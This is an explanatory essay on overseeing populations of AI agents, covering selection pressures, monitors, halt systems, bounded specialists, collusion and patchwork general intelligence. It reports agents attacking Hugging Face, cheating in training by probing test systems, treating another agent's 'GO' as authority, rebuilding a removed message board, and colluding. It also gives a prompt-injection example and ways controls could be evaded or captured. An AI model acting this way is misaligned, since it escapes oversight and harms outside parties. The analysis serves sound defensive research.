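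The same can happen by accident in ordinary work. For example, one agent in an online shop copies customers' addresses into a shared folder so that another can print labels. A third agent publishes everything in the folder on the shop's website, because until now it held only product pictures. Each agent's record looks harmless, and the mistake is visible only to someone who tracks what enters and leaves the folder. Baronchelli's August 2026 essay *AI* raises the same problem for plans. A group may store its strategy across many agents and files, so that no single record contains all of it. Monitors therefore need to cover shared folders, databases and message boards as well as individual agents.

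### Selection for what pays

A population that copies its most profitable agents will get more of whatever behavior earns money. For example, a company might have two kinds of customer-service agent and pay both $1 for each request they close.

| Kind of agent | Requests closed per hour | Requests solved per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 9 |
| Hasty | 20 | 6 |

If the company copies agents in proportion to their income, the ratio of hasty to careful agents doubles each round. Hasty agents that start as 1% of the population make up 91% after ten rounds. The average agent then closes 19.1 requests an hour, up from 10.1, but solves only 6.3, down from 9.0. A manager who looks only at closed requests sees steady improvement.

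The company can reverse this by checking results. If it checks one closed request in ten and fines the agent F dollars for each unsolved one it finds, a careful agent earns 10 − 0.1F dollars an hour and a hasty agent earns 20 − 1.4F. Careful agents earn more once the fine exceeds about $7.70. Selection then favours careful agents, but it works only against faults that the check can detect.

Training resembles such a market because it makes rewarded behaviour more common. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the test system increased during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The training reinforced this behaviour, which may be one reason the model used similar methods in July. Forbidden communication between agents also became more common during such a run.

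The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Many already had the answer, which was all that OpenAI's version of the test required, but they had read about a stricter version and believed that the answer alone would not count. Agents can therefore continue a habit in settings where it is no longer rewarded, so changing the rewards may not remove it quickly.

Selection can work in the principal's favor. In Economy of Minds, agents that competed to reduce the cost of sending data did reduce it, because the reward measured almost exactly what the researchers wanted. The danger that selection will work against the principal grows with the gap between what people want and what they can measure.

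Human oversight also depends on who sets the agents' payments. A company that runs an internal market can change them. When agents from many owners compete, the rewards come from other participants, and an owner that restrains its own agents may lose business. Bariach and Law add that a group of well-behaved agents doesn't necessarily behave well, and that any open environment will contain agents with other values.

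### Who answers for the result

Baronchelli uses Thomas Hobbes's distinction between an actor, who acts on another's behalf, and an author, who authorised the act and is bound by it. If an agent buys a train ticket with its principal's permission, the principal is the author of the purchase. But when thousands of agents deal with each other, they also settle on usual prices and standard terms that nobody authorised, even though people authorised each deal.

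Asking what would have happened without a particular agent doesn't settle who is responsible. By that test, each agent in the earlier chain of three got credit for the whole report. In a large market, the same test can make every agent seem harmless. Suppose 1,000 sellers' agents have learned to charge $1 more than the competitive price. If any one of them had stayed out of the market, customers would still have paid the extra $1.

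It is clearer who is responsible when all the agents belong to one organisation. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face, but the agents were clearly OpenAI's. OpenAI notified Hugging Face, disclosed its involvement and changed its controls.

Even when a population of agents has one owner, the agents can lose track of who has authority. During the attack, one agent recognised that its next step would be unauthorised and paused. Another agent, which had no more authority than the first, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and continued.

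A safer rule is for agents to treat a message from another agent as information, not permission, unless they can trace its authority back to a principal. OpenAI is building training tasks to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. A few agents left the message board because they considered the activity unethical, and others argued against particular actions. But OpenAI discovered the attack through a security alert, so people can't rely on a warning from agents that refuse to take part.

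### Inspecting a hierarchy and a market

In a hierarchy, the obvious place for people to start checking is the lead's plan. If a lead sent 999 helpers 500 tokens of instructions each, a person could read all the instructions in about 28 hours, whereas reading everything the Fermat agents wrote would take 50 years. Stopping the lead stops new assignments, but helpers that already have a task will continue until something stops them too.

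A drawback of hierarchies is that a lead that misunderstands a job misdirects every agent below it. If a lead misunderstands 2% of jobs and each job has 100 parts, every part is wrong in 2% of jobs. If 100 agents in a market each read their own contract instead, with an independent 2% chance of misunderstanding it, the average number of wrong parts is the same, but 87% of jobs contain at least one error and a job that is wrong throughout is practically impossible. For an overseer with time for only one check, the lead's plan is the most useful thing to read because it affects every part, whereas one check in a market covers only one part.

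A market leaves a record of every bid, contract and payment, so people can see which agent did a task and what it cost. In a chain of sales, a sudden drop in price may show where the work went wrong. But people can't tell from a payment why an agent made a particular bid, or whether a low price was honest or overconfident.

Markets also have no lead agent that people can stop. If a company runs the auction, it can suspend bidding, but a market among many owners may have no operator with that power. This is a serious problem because markets can move quickly. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, a large automated selling program interacted with high-speed traders, and US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. A response that took 2.5 hours, as OpenAI's did in September, would have come too late.

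A population may also acquire a leader that nobody appointed. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent asked the others to wait while it prepared its next step, and they did. This gave the agents some of the coordination of a hierarchy, but OpenAI had no written plan that it could read and did not know that this agent mattered.

### Safeguards in use

Anthropic combined three safeguards in the 1,000-agent run that proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access. It could connect only to a gateway, which passed requests to the model and to the team's shared repository and database. A classifier checked whether each command and file edit was allowed before it ran. A separate monitor reviewed all the actions offline.

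Martin explains that no single layer is enough to contain a team of agents. Like Cursor's reviewers, the classifier and the monitor protect best if they miss different things. The classifier can prevent an action, while an offline monitor can only reveal it.

A mathematical proof is an easy case for such controls, because the agents needed nothing from the internet. An agent that books travel or answers customers can't work in complete isolation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company changes its safeguards as a model gains wider access. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, because it does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. Once employees use the model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI then depends more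 on the model's behaviour, classifiers and monitoring. A model must pass a safety review before each increase in access.

OpenAI has built a central system that tracks all the models running in its research and can stop them in an emergency. OpenAI reports in *Control Room* that output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system halts models where they produce their output, so researchers' programs don't need their own stop buttons. If the system fails, the models stop too. The halt works equally well on a hierarchy and a market, since agents in both need a model's output to act.

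If 1,000 agents each act once a minute, they take about 580 actions in 35 seconds, far fewer than 150,000. But a halt cannot undo what the agents have already done, and the 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop them. If most of the delay in September came from making that decision, a faster switch would have saved little time. OpenAI's system now stops a job automatically if a monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Automatic halts avoid the delay, but every false alarm interrupts useful work, so they suit simple rules that are rarely broken by accident.

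Agents may also continue a behaviour after the channel they used for it is removed. When OpenAI's repairs erased the first message board, agents built another within days. Overseers therefore have to watch how a population responds to a control, as well as confirm that the control is in place.

### Agents that cross organisational boundaries

All of these safeguards assume that one organisation controls the agents. Reid and colleagues wrote their August 2026 report for organisations whose agents will increasingly deal with agents outside the organisation's control. They distinguish three situations by how much governance the agents are certain to share.

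| Governance | Who sets the rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation, for every agent | An insurer's agents process claims internally |
| Federated | Several organisations, by agreement | Companies' agents trade in a shared marketplace |
| Open | No central authority | Agents meet on the public internet |

An insurer that owns all the agents in a system can read their records, change their instructions and stop them. In a marketplace, it can do this only to its own agents, not to the agents they deal with. If a shop's agent and a supplier's agent fall into a loop of orders and cancellations, each company sees only its own side of the exchange. Fixing the loop may require rules that both companies accepted beforehand, such as keeping a shared log and letting an operator suspend trading. On the open internet, an agent may not even be able to find out who owns the agent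 it is dealing with.

Each step also keeps the risks of the one before it. An organisation that joins a marketplace still has to control its own agents, but it also faces other owners with different incentives. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to work out which situation applies before deciding whether to deploy an agent. In open environments, the two options are to restrict narrowly what the agent may do, or to let general-purpose agents take part under several overlapping authorities, with no single one in charge.

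Reid and colleagues identify who could act on each risk they discuss, and they find some risks that no existing body can handle. They leave open what governments should do about these. Baronchelli expects a few large platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would prefer to divide governing powers among different institutions, as human markets do, and proposes judging any arrangement by whether a person it harms can reach someone with the authority to put things right.

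## Whether a collective of specialists is safer than one general system

Oversight would be easier if no agent could do much harm by itself. Some researchers therefore want to build advanced AI as a collection of specialists, each with narrow abilities and few permissions. They see this as an alternative to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system that can do any task people routinely do. Others warn that such a collection could acquire general ability as a whole while every member still looked harmless.

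### A pool of services instead of one agent

Discussions of very advanced AI long centred on a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services, in which general ability belongs to a pool of systems as a whole and each system does a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft. Some of these systems have the task of developing new services. They design, train and test a new product when people want something the pool can't yet do, and that product never has to modify itself.

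Drexler uses translation to argue that a very capable system need not be dangerous. A translator benefits from knowing history, law and chemistry, so there is no natural limit to the knowledge it can use, but its task is only to turn one text into another. He argues that planning anything else would waste computing time, so a developer who optimises the translator for quality and speed also removes such planning.

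This works only if training rewards exactly the task people want done. Otherwise, strong optimisation can also reinforce behaviour that nobody wanted. OpenAI's models, for example, increasingly tried to cheat during training by probing the system that tested them.

The proposal also assumes that developers will build specialists. Most of the populations described so far consist of copies of one general model with different instructions. Telling such a model to check invoices leaves its other abilities in place. Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that training one model on everything "has proved unexpectedly powerful", but expects cost to favour specialists in the end. The cost of training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the amount of training text. The best amount of text also grows with the number of parameters,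 so

training cost ∝ parameters²

One model with 500 billion parameters therefore costs as much to train as 10,000 models with 5 billion each. Together the small models have 100 times as many parameters, and each is much cheaper to run. However, the calculation overstates the specialists' advantage, because every small model has to learn the same grammar and common knowledge. It also leaves out the cost of collecting expert data for each field, which Drexler thinks AI assistants will reduce.

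### What limits on each agent can prevent

Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, go further than Drexler and want developers to deliberately limit agents. A developer can restrict what an agent reads, which tools it uses, how much it remembers and how far ahead it plans. In a bounded multi-agent system, every agent has such limits, and the developer also designs the connections between agents.

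Suppose a shop has one agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their records and sends replies. An attacker emails it a hidden instruction to forward the whole customer list. The agent can read the instruction, open the list and send it. This combination of abilities is known in computer security as the "lethal trifecta".

The shop can divide these powers among three agents. One reads the email and passes on only an order number and one of five types of request. Another looks up that order and reports its status. The third writes the reply, which it can send only to the address on file. If the attacker deceives the first agent, that agent still can't access the customer list. This protection depends on the narrow format of the messages, because if the first agent could send free text to the second, it could pass along the attacker's instruction.

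Limits on permissions are the best-supported part of the case for specialists, because they work however capable the model is. Limits on ability are much less certain to work. Hyland and colleagues list as an open problem whether a developer can restrict one ability, such as planning, without the agent compensating through another. Some useful abilities are also dangerous. An agent that finds security flaws for a repair team could find the same flaws for an attacker. The developer can still let one agent find flaws and require another agent or a person to approve any use of them.

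Narrow agents should also be easier to replace. If a shop's translation agent starts making mistakes, the shop can replace it without changing its accounting agent. Retraining a general model to translate better might make it worse at accounting, since both tasks use the same parameters. However, Hyland and colleagues cite research in which training a model on one narrow task led it to behave badly on unrelated ones.

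The case that a group of specialists is easier to inspect rests mostly on comparisons with companies, markets and living organisms, not on experiments with AI agents. Its proponents accept that a group may behave less predictably than a single model, but argue that people can read the messages between agents more easily than the internal workings of a large network. That advantage may not last. *Orchestrating Intelligence* predicts that agents will replace text with numerical representations taken directly from inside their models, which would be faster but unreadable to people.

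### Using specialists to check one another

A pool of specialists can include critics. Drexler proposes having several systems answer a question and others check the answers for errors or deception. The danger is that the critics will collude with the systems they check, but Drexler thinks developers can prevent this by choosing the right conditions.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
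|---|---|
| Few agents have to take part | Many agents have to take part |
| The plan works even if some refuse | A single refusal ruins the plan |
| Agents have similar histories and goals | Agents have different histories and goals |
| Agents meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each agent decides once, mostly unobserved |
| Everyone knows that these conditions hold | Agents know little about the others' situation |

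Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiments support parts of the table, since collusion shrank with five sellers or when one seller couldn't see its rival's past prices. Variety also helps honest critics because, like Cursor's reviewers, they work best together if they miss different things. But variety may be hard to get, since Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that mixing models from different companies did little to reduce collusion.

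The Hugging Face attack took place mostly under the conditions in the left-hand column. The agents all came from one company and shared a message board, and the attack continued after some of them refused to help.

### A lead agent can bring the general system back

Hyland and colleagues warn that if combining the specialists' work takes a highly capable lead agent with unrestricted access to information and tools, that agent is itself the kind of general system the specialists were meant to replace. They propose limiting lead agents to assigning work, having several independent leads check each other, and referring safety-critical decisions to people.

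Restricting what a lead can do by itself isn't enough. *Orchestrating Intelligence* points out that a model trained only to coordinate others could direct enormous resources while having few abilities of its own. If a lead can't write programs but can give orders to 999 agents that can, an attacker who deceives the lead gains the use of all 999. The workers must therefore also be able to refuse orders outside the lead's mandate.

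It is unclear how much a limited lead would reduce performance, because Kim and colleagues' tests and Cursor's experiment give conflicting evidence on whether the lead needs the stronger model. A lead that can see only part of a job may also fail to notice that two parts don't fit together, and catching such problems is one of the main reasons to have a lead.

### General ability that no member has

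*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) makes the main argument against relying on specialists for safety. It suggests that general ability may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that have complementary skills but are not AGIs individually. Developers could miss this ability if they test only individual agents.

Their example is a financial report. Agent A can plan and write but can't obtain the data. It asks agent B to find market news and company filings, and agent C to extract revenue and income from them. Agent D, which can run programs, calculates the trends, and A writes the summary. The four agents can produce the report together, although each would fail a test that asked it to produce the whole report alone.

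The number of such combinations grows quickly. Suppose there are ten skills, and each task needs a different set of three, which makes 120 possible tasks. Three agents have three different skills each, with no overlap, and a fourth has the remaining one. Tested separately, the first three can do one task each and the fourth can do none. If they can hand work to each other without loss, together they can do all 120. A fifth agent with one new skill makes another 45 tasks possible, although it can't do any of them alone.

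Real handovers lose information, so the count is an upper limit. The count also shows why a network's abilities could jump suddenly. Tomašev and colleagues think a better program for assigning tasks might cause such a jump even if none of the agents changed. A network might not need a lead agent, because agents could find each other in a directory and buy the skills they lack. Common standards for connecting agents make this easier. High costs of setting up and connecting agents would keep the network sparse and delay the process.

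People could also supply skills that a network of agents lacks. If the network sets its own objectives and hires people only for narrow jobs, such as inspecting a building, Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. Tests that include only software would miss the skills that people supply.

There is good evidence that groups can succeed where their members can't. In Economy of Minds, for instance, agents with one tool each did slightly better at financial research than the strongest alternative. But there is little evidence that narrow agents can combine into a general system. The successes in finance and mathematics were each in a single field, and the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem ran on a powerful general model.

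The premise that general ability will appear in networks before single models has become weaker. Tomašev and colleagues support it partly by noting that most models could handle only programming tasks that would take a person less than three hours. Single models have since become much more capable. Even if a single model becomes an AGI first, a network that includes it could have abilities that testing the model alone would miss.

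### What a test of the whole would measure

Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for tasks that a network regularly solves and no member can solve alone, across many fields. One way to express the result is

collective gain = tasks that only the group solves / all tasks

Suppose a test has 200 tasks, and 90 of them can be solved by at least one member working alone. The group solves 130, including 60 that no member could solve alone, so the collective gain is 60 out of 200, or 30%. The difference between the totals, 40, understates what the group adds because the group also failed 20 tasks that a member could have solved alone. For safety, the important tasks would be harmful ones, such as breaking into a simulated company network.

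To test whether a group of agents can do something its members can't do alone, evaluators need to give each member as many attempts as the whole group gets. An agent that solves a task one time in five has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, so a group of ten such agents may seem to have a new ability when it has only had more tries.

Testing every possible group is infeasible because 100 agents can form 3,921,225 different teams of four, and each new agent adds more. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose monitoring which agents actually work together and looking for stable groups that exchange a lot of information. They would also track the hardest tasks that groups complete and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. If general ability builds up gradually, the trend in these measures may be more informative than any single threshold.

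A company can do this with its own agents. In a network with many owners, there might be no one who sees all the exchanges, and a company that tests its own agent can't know which other agents it will deal with later. The test would also have to be repeated, since agents can disappear, return as copies or create helpers.

Drexler's proposal is compatible with such tests, since *Reframing Superintelligence* calls for testing both components and whole systems. It also warns that linked services could start to behave like a single agent without anyone intending it. Tomašev and colleagues think a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate exchanges between agents more easily than the reasoning inside one model. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much narrowness alone improves safety than about whether to build specialists.

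### Whether teams will outperform any single system

Another argument is that the most powerful AI will be a team, regardless of what developers prefer. A team can let its best member do all the work, so it should never do worse than that member, and it will do better if the others can help at all. Companies and governments achieve things that no individual can, and the same should apply to teams of AI systems, however intelligent each system is.

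Training a large model usually costs far more than running another copy of it, so even a developer that spends most of its money on training can afford a team of agents. This answers the objection that the computing power for extra agents could go into a better single model instead. Tomašev and colleagues add that agents have advantages over human organisations because they can exchange information very quickly and a lead agent can communicate directly with every worker.

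The weak premise in the argument for teams is that a team can always fall back on its best member. It must identify the best member for the task and let that member decide. Li and colleagues found that groups often fail to use information that only one member has, and Kim and colleagues' teams did no better on average than single agents. Teams therefore won't outperform a single system at everything, but the argument for them is strong for large jobs that divide well.

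If it is right, the choice between one general system and many specialists omits the most likely outcome, many general agents. A team of 1,000 copies of a general model has both the dangerous abilities of each agent and the coordination problems of a large population. Separate permissions make the team somewhat safer, but it gains little safety from variety or narrow abilities.

### Economies partly separate from the human one

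If a network of agents can be dangerous even when no single agent is, safeguards have to cover the exchanges between agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes the "sandbox economy", a set of linked markets in which agents trade with each other. Such economies differ in whether anyone designed them and in how easily they and the outside world affect each other.

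| | Sealed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | A closed market for experiments with agents | A market with controlled links to the human economy |
| Accidental | Agents trade mainly with each other because dealing with people is difficult | Agents simply take part in the human economy |

*Virtual Agent Economies* predicts that the agent economy will be accidental and open unless people act to prevent it. No company can prevent this alone, because the economy's openness depends on everyone's choices. A company that keeps its agents behind controlled links may lose business to one that doesn't.

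In a designed economy, an auction could settle competing requests. Suppose two people's agents want the same holiday flat. The agent whose principal cares less can give way in return for credits and spend them later on something that matters more. A cap on converting credits into ordinary money can also limit losses outside the market. If the cap is $10,000 a day, a crash or theft inside the market can take out at most that much on the first day. The cap doesn't prevent other kinds of harm, such as agents publishing private data.

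Equal budgets would not make such auctions fair if some people had better agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* predicts that principals will want ever faster bargaining, which could widen the gap between those with strong agents and those with weak ones. In Project Deal, Opus and Haiku agents negotiated different prices, which suggests this concern is realistic.

*Distributional AGI Safety* sets out more detailed rules for these markets:

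- **Reputation.** Every agent has a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, so it can't escape a bad record by returning under another name. Before a high-risk task, it deposits money that it loses if it acts maliciously or negligently. As with fines for collusion, a lower chance of detection calls for a larger deposit.
- **Audits.** A shared log records transactions and decisions. Each entry includes a code calculated from the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain and reveals the change.
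- **Limits.** Agents can use only the tools and data their registered role requires. Small fees discourage floods of messages. At a tenth of a cent each, the 2.4 million requests that Anthropic's agents sent in one test would have cost $2,400. Automatic brakes slow or stop trading when activity becomes unusual.

Barriers between markets address the patchwork problem most directly. For example, an agent that runs programs could reach one that holds private data only through a monitored gateway. In the example with ten skills, splitting the skills equally between two sealed markets would cut the possible tasks from 120 to 20. That would prevent many dangerous combinations, but also most useful ones.

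These rules borrow from human institutions. Hyland and colleagues consider this a major advantage of multi-agent systems, since people have long experience of regulating markets and almost none of controlling a single superhuman system. In an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, published penalties greatly reduced collusion, which is some evidence that this experience carries over to AI agents. But the market was small and simulated, and Tomašev and colleagues describe many of their own measures as not yet fully developed.

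### Enforcement, leaks and control of the rules

Enforcing an agreement can cost more than the agreement is worth. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines agents that make millions of tiny deals, such as compensating residents for the fumes a lorry brings into their street. Spending $20 to settle a five-cent dispute would not be worthwhile. Krier suggests automated escrow, in which a program holds the payment until the other side has done its part, together with reputations that suffer when an agent breaks a deal.

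Escrow still requires a way to tell whether the work is good. A program can check that a translation arrived on time but not that it is accurate. Tomašev and colleagues propose AI judges for such cases, but an agent might deceive or manipulate the judge. Agents could also learn to stay just below the limits that trigger an alarm. The proposed answer is to keep some limits secret and change them. This makes cheating harder, but it also makes it harder for honest owners to know the rules.

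Safety checks can put careful agents at a disadvantage. Suppose the checks add ten cents to the cost of a $1 task, and buyers can't tell which agents perform them. Agents that skip the checks can charge less and take business from those that don't. A safety certificate would let careful agents charge more, but only if the certifier can measure risks that are often hard to estimate beforehand.

The links to the outside world also create what Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. A completely sealed economy would be useless, because its value lies in booking real flats or designing real medicines. But any link that lets useful work out could also let out stolen data or a harmful program. Requiring humans to approve important actions would not fully solve this, because a capable network could overwhelm or mislead them.

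Finally, somebody has to run the identity register, the exchange and the emergency brakes, and could use that control to exclude rivals or disable the safeguards. Tomašev and colleagues consider the possibility that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could seize this control. Krier raises a related objection from the economist Daron Acemoglu, that people with political power can't credibly promise not to exploit it. Rules that everyone accepted at the start may therefore change once one group controls enforcement.

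Dividing control among several institutions would make capture harder, but it could slow the response to an emergency. One solution would be to let any one of them halt trading but require several to agree before it restarts. A single captured institution could then interrupt the market but not rewrite its rules or turn off its safeguards.
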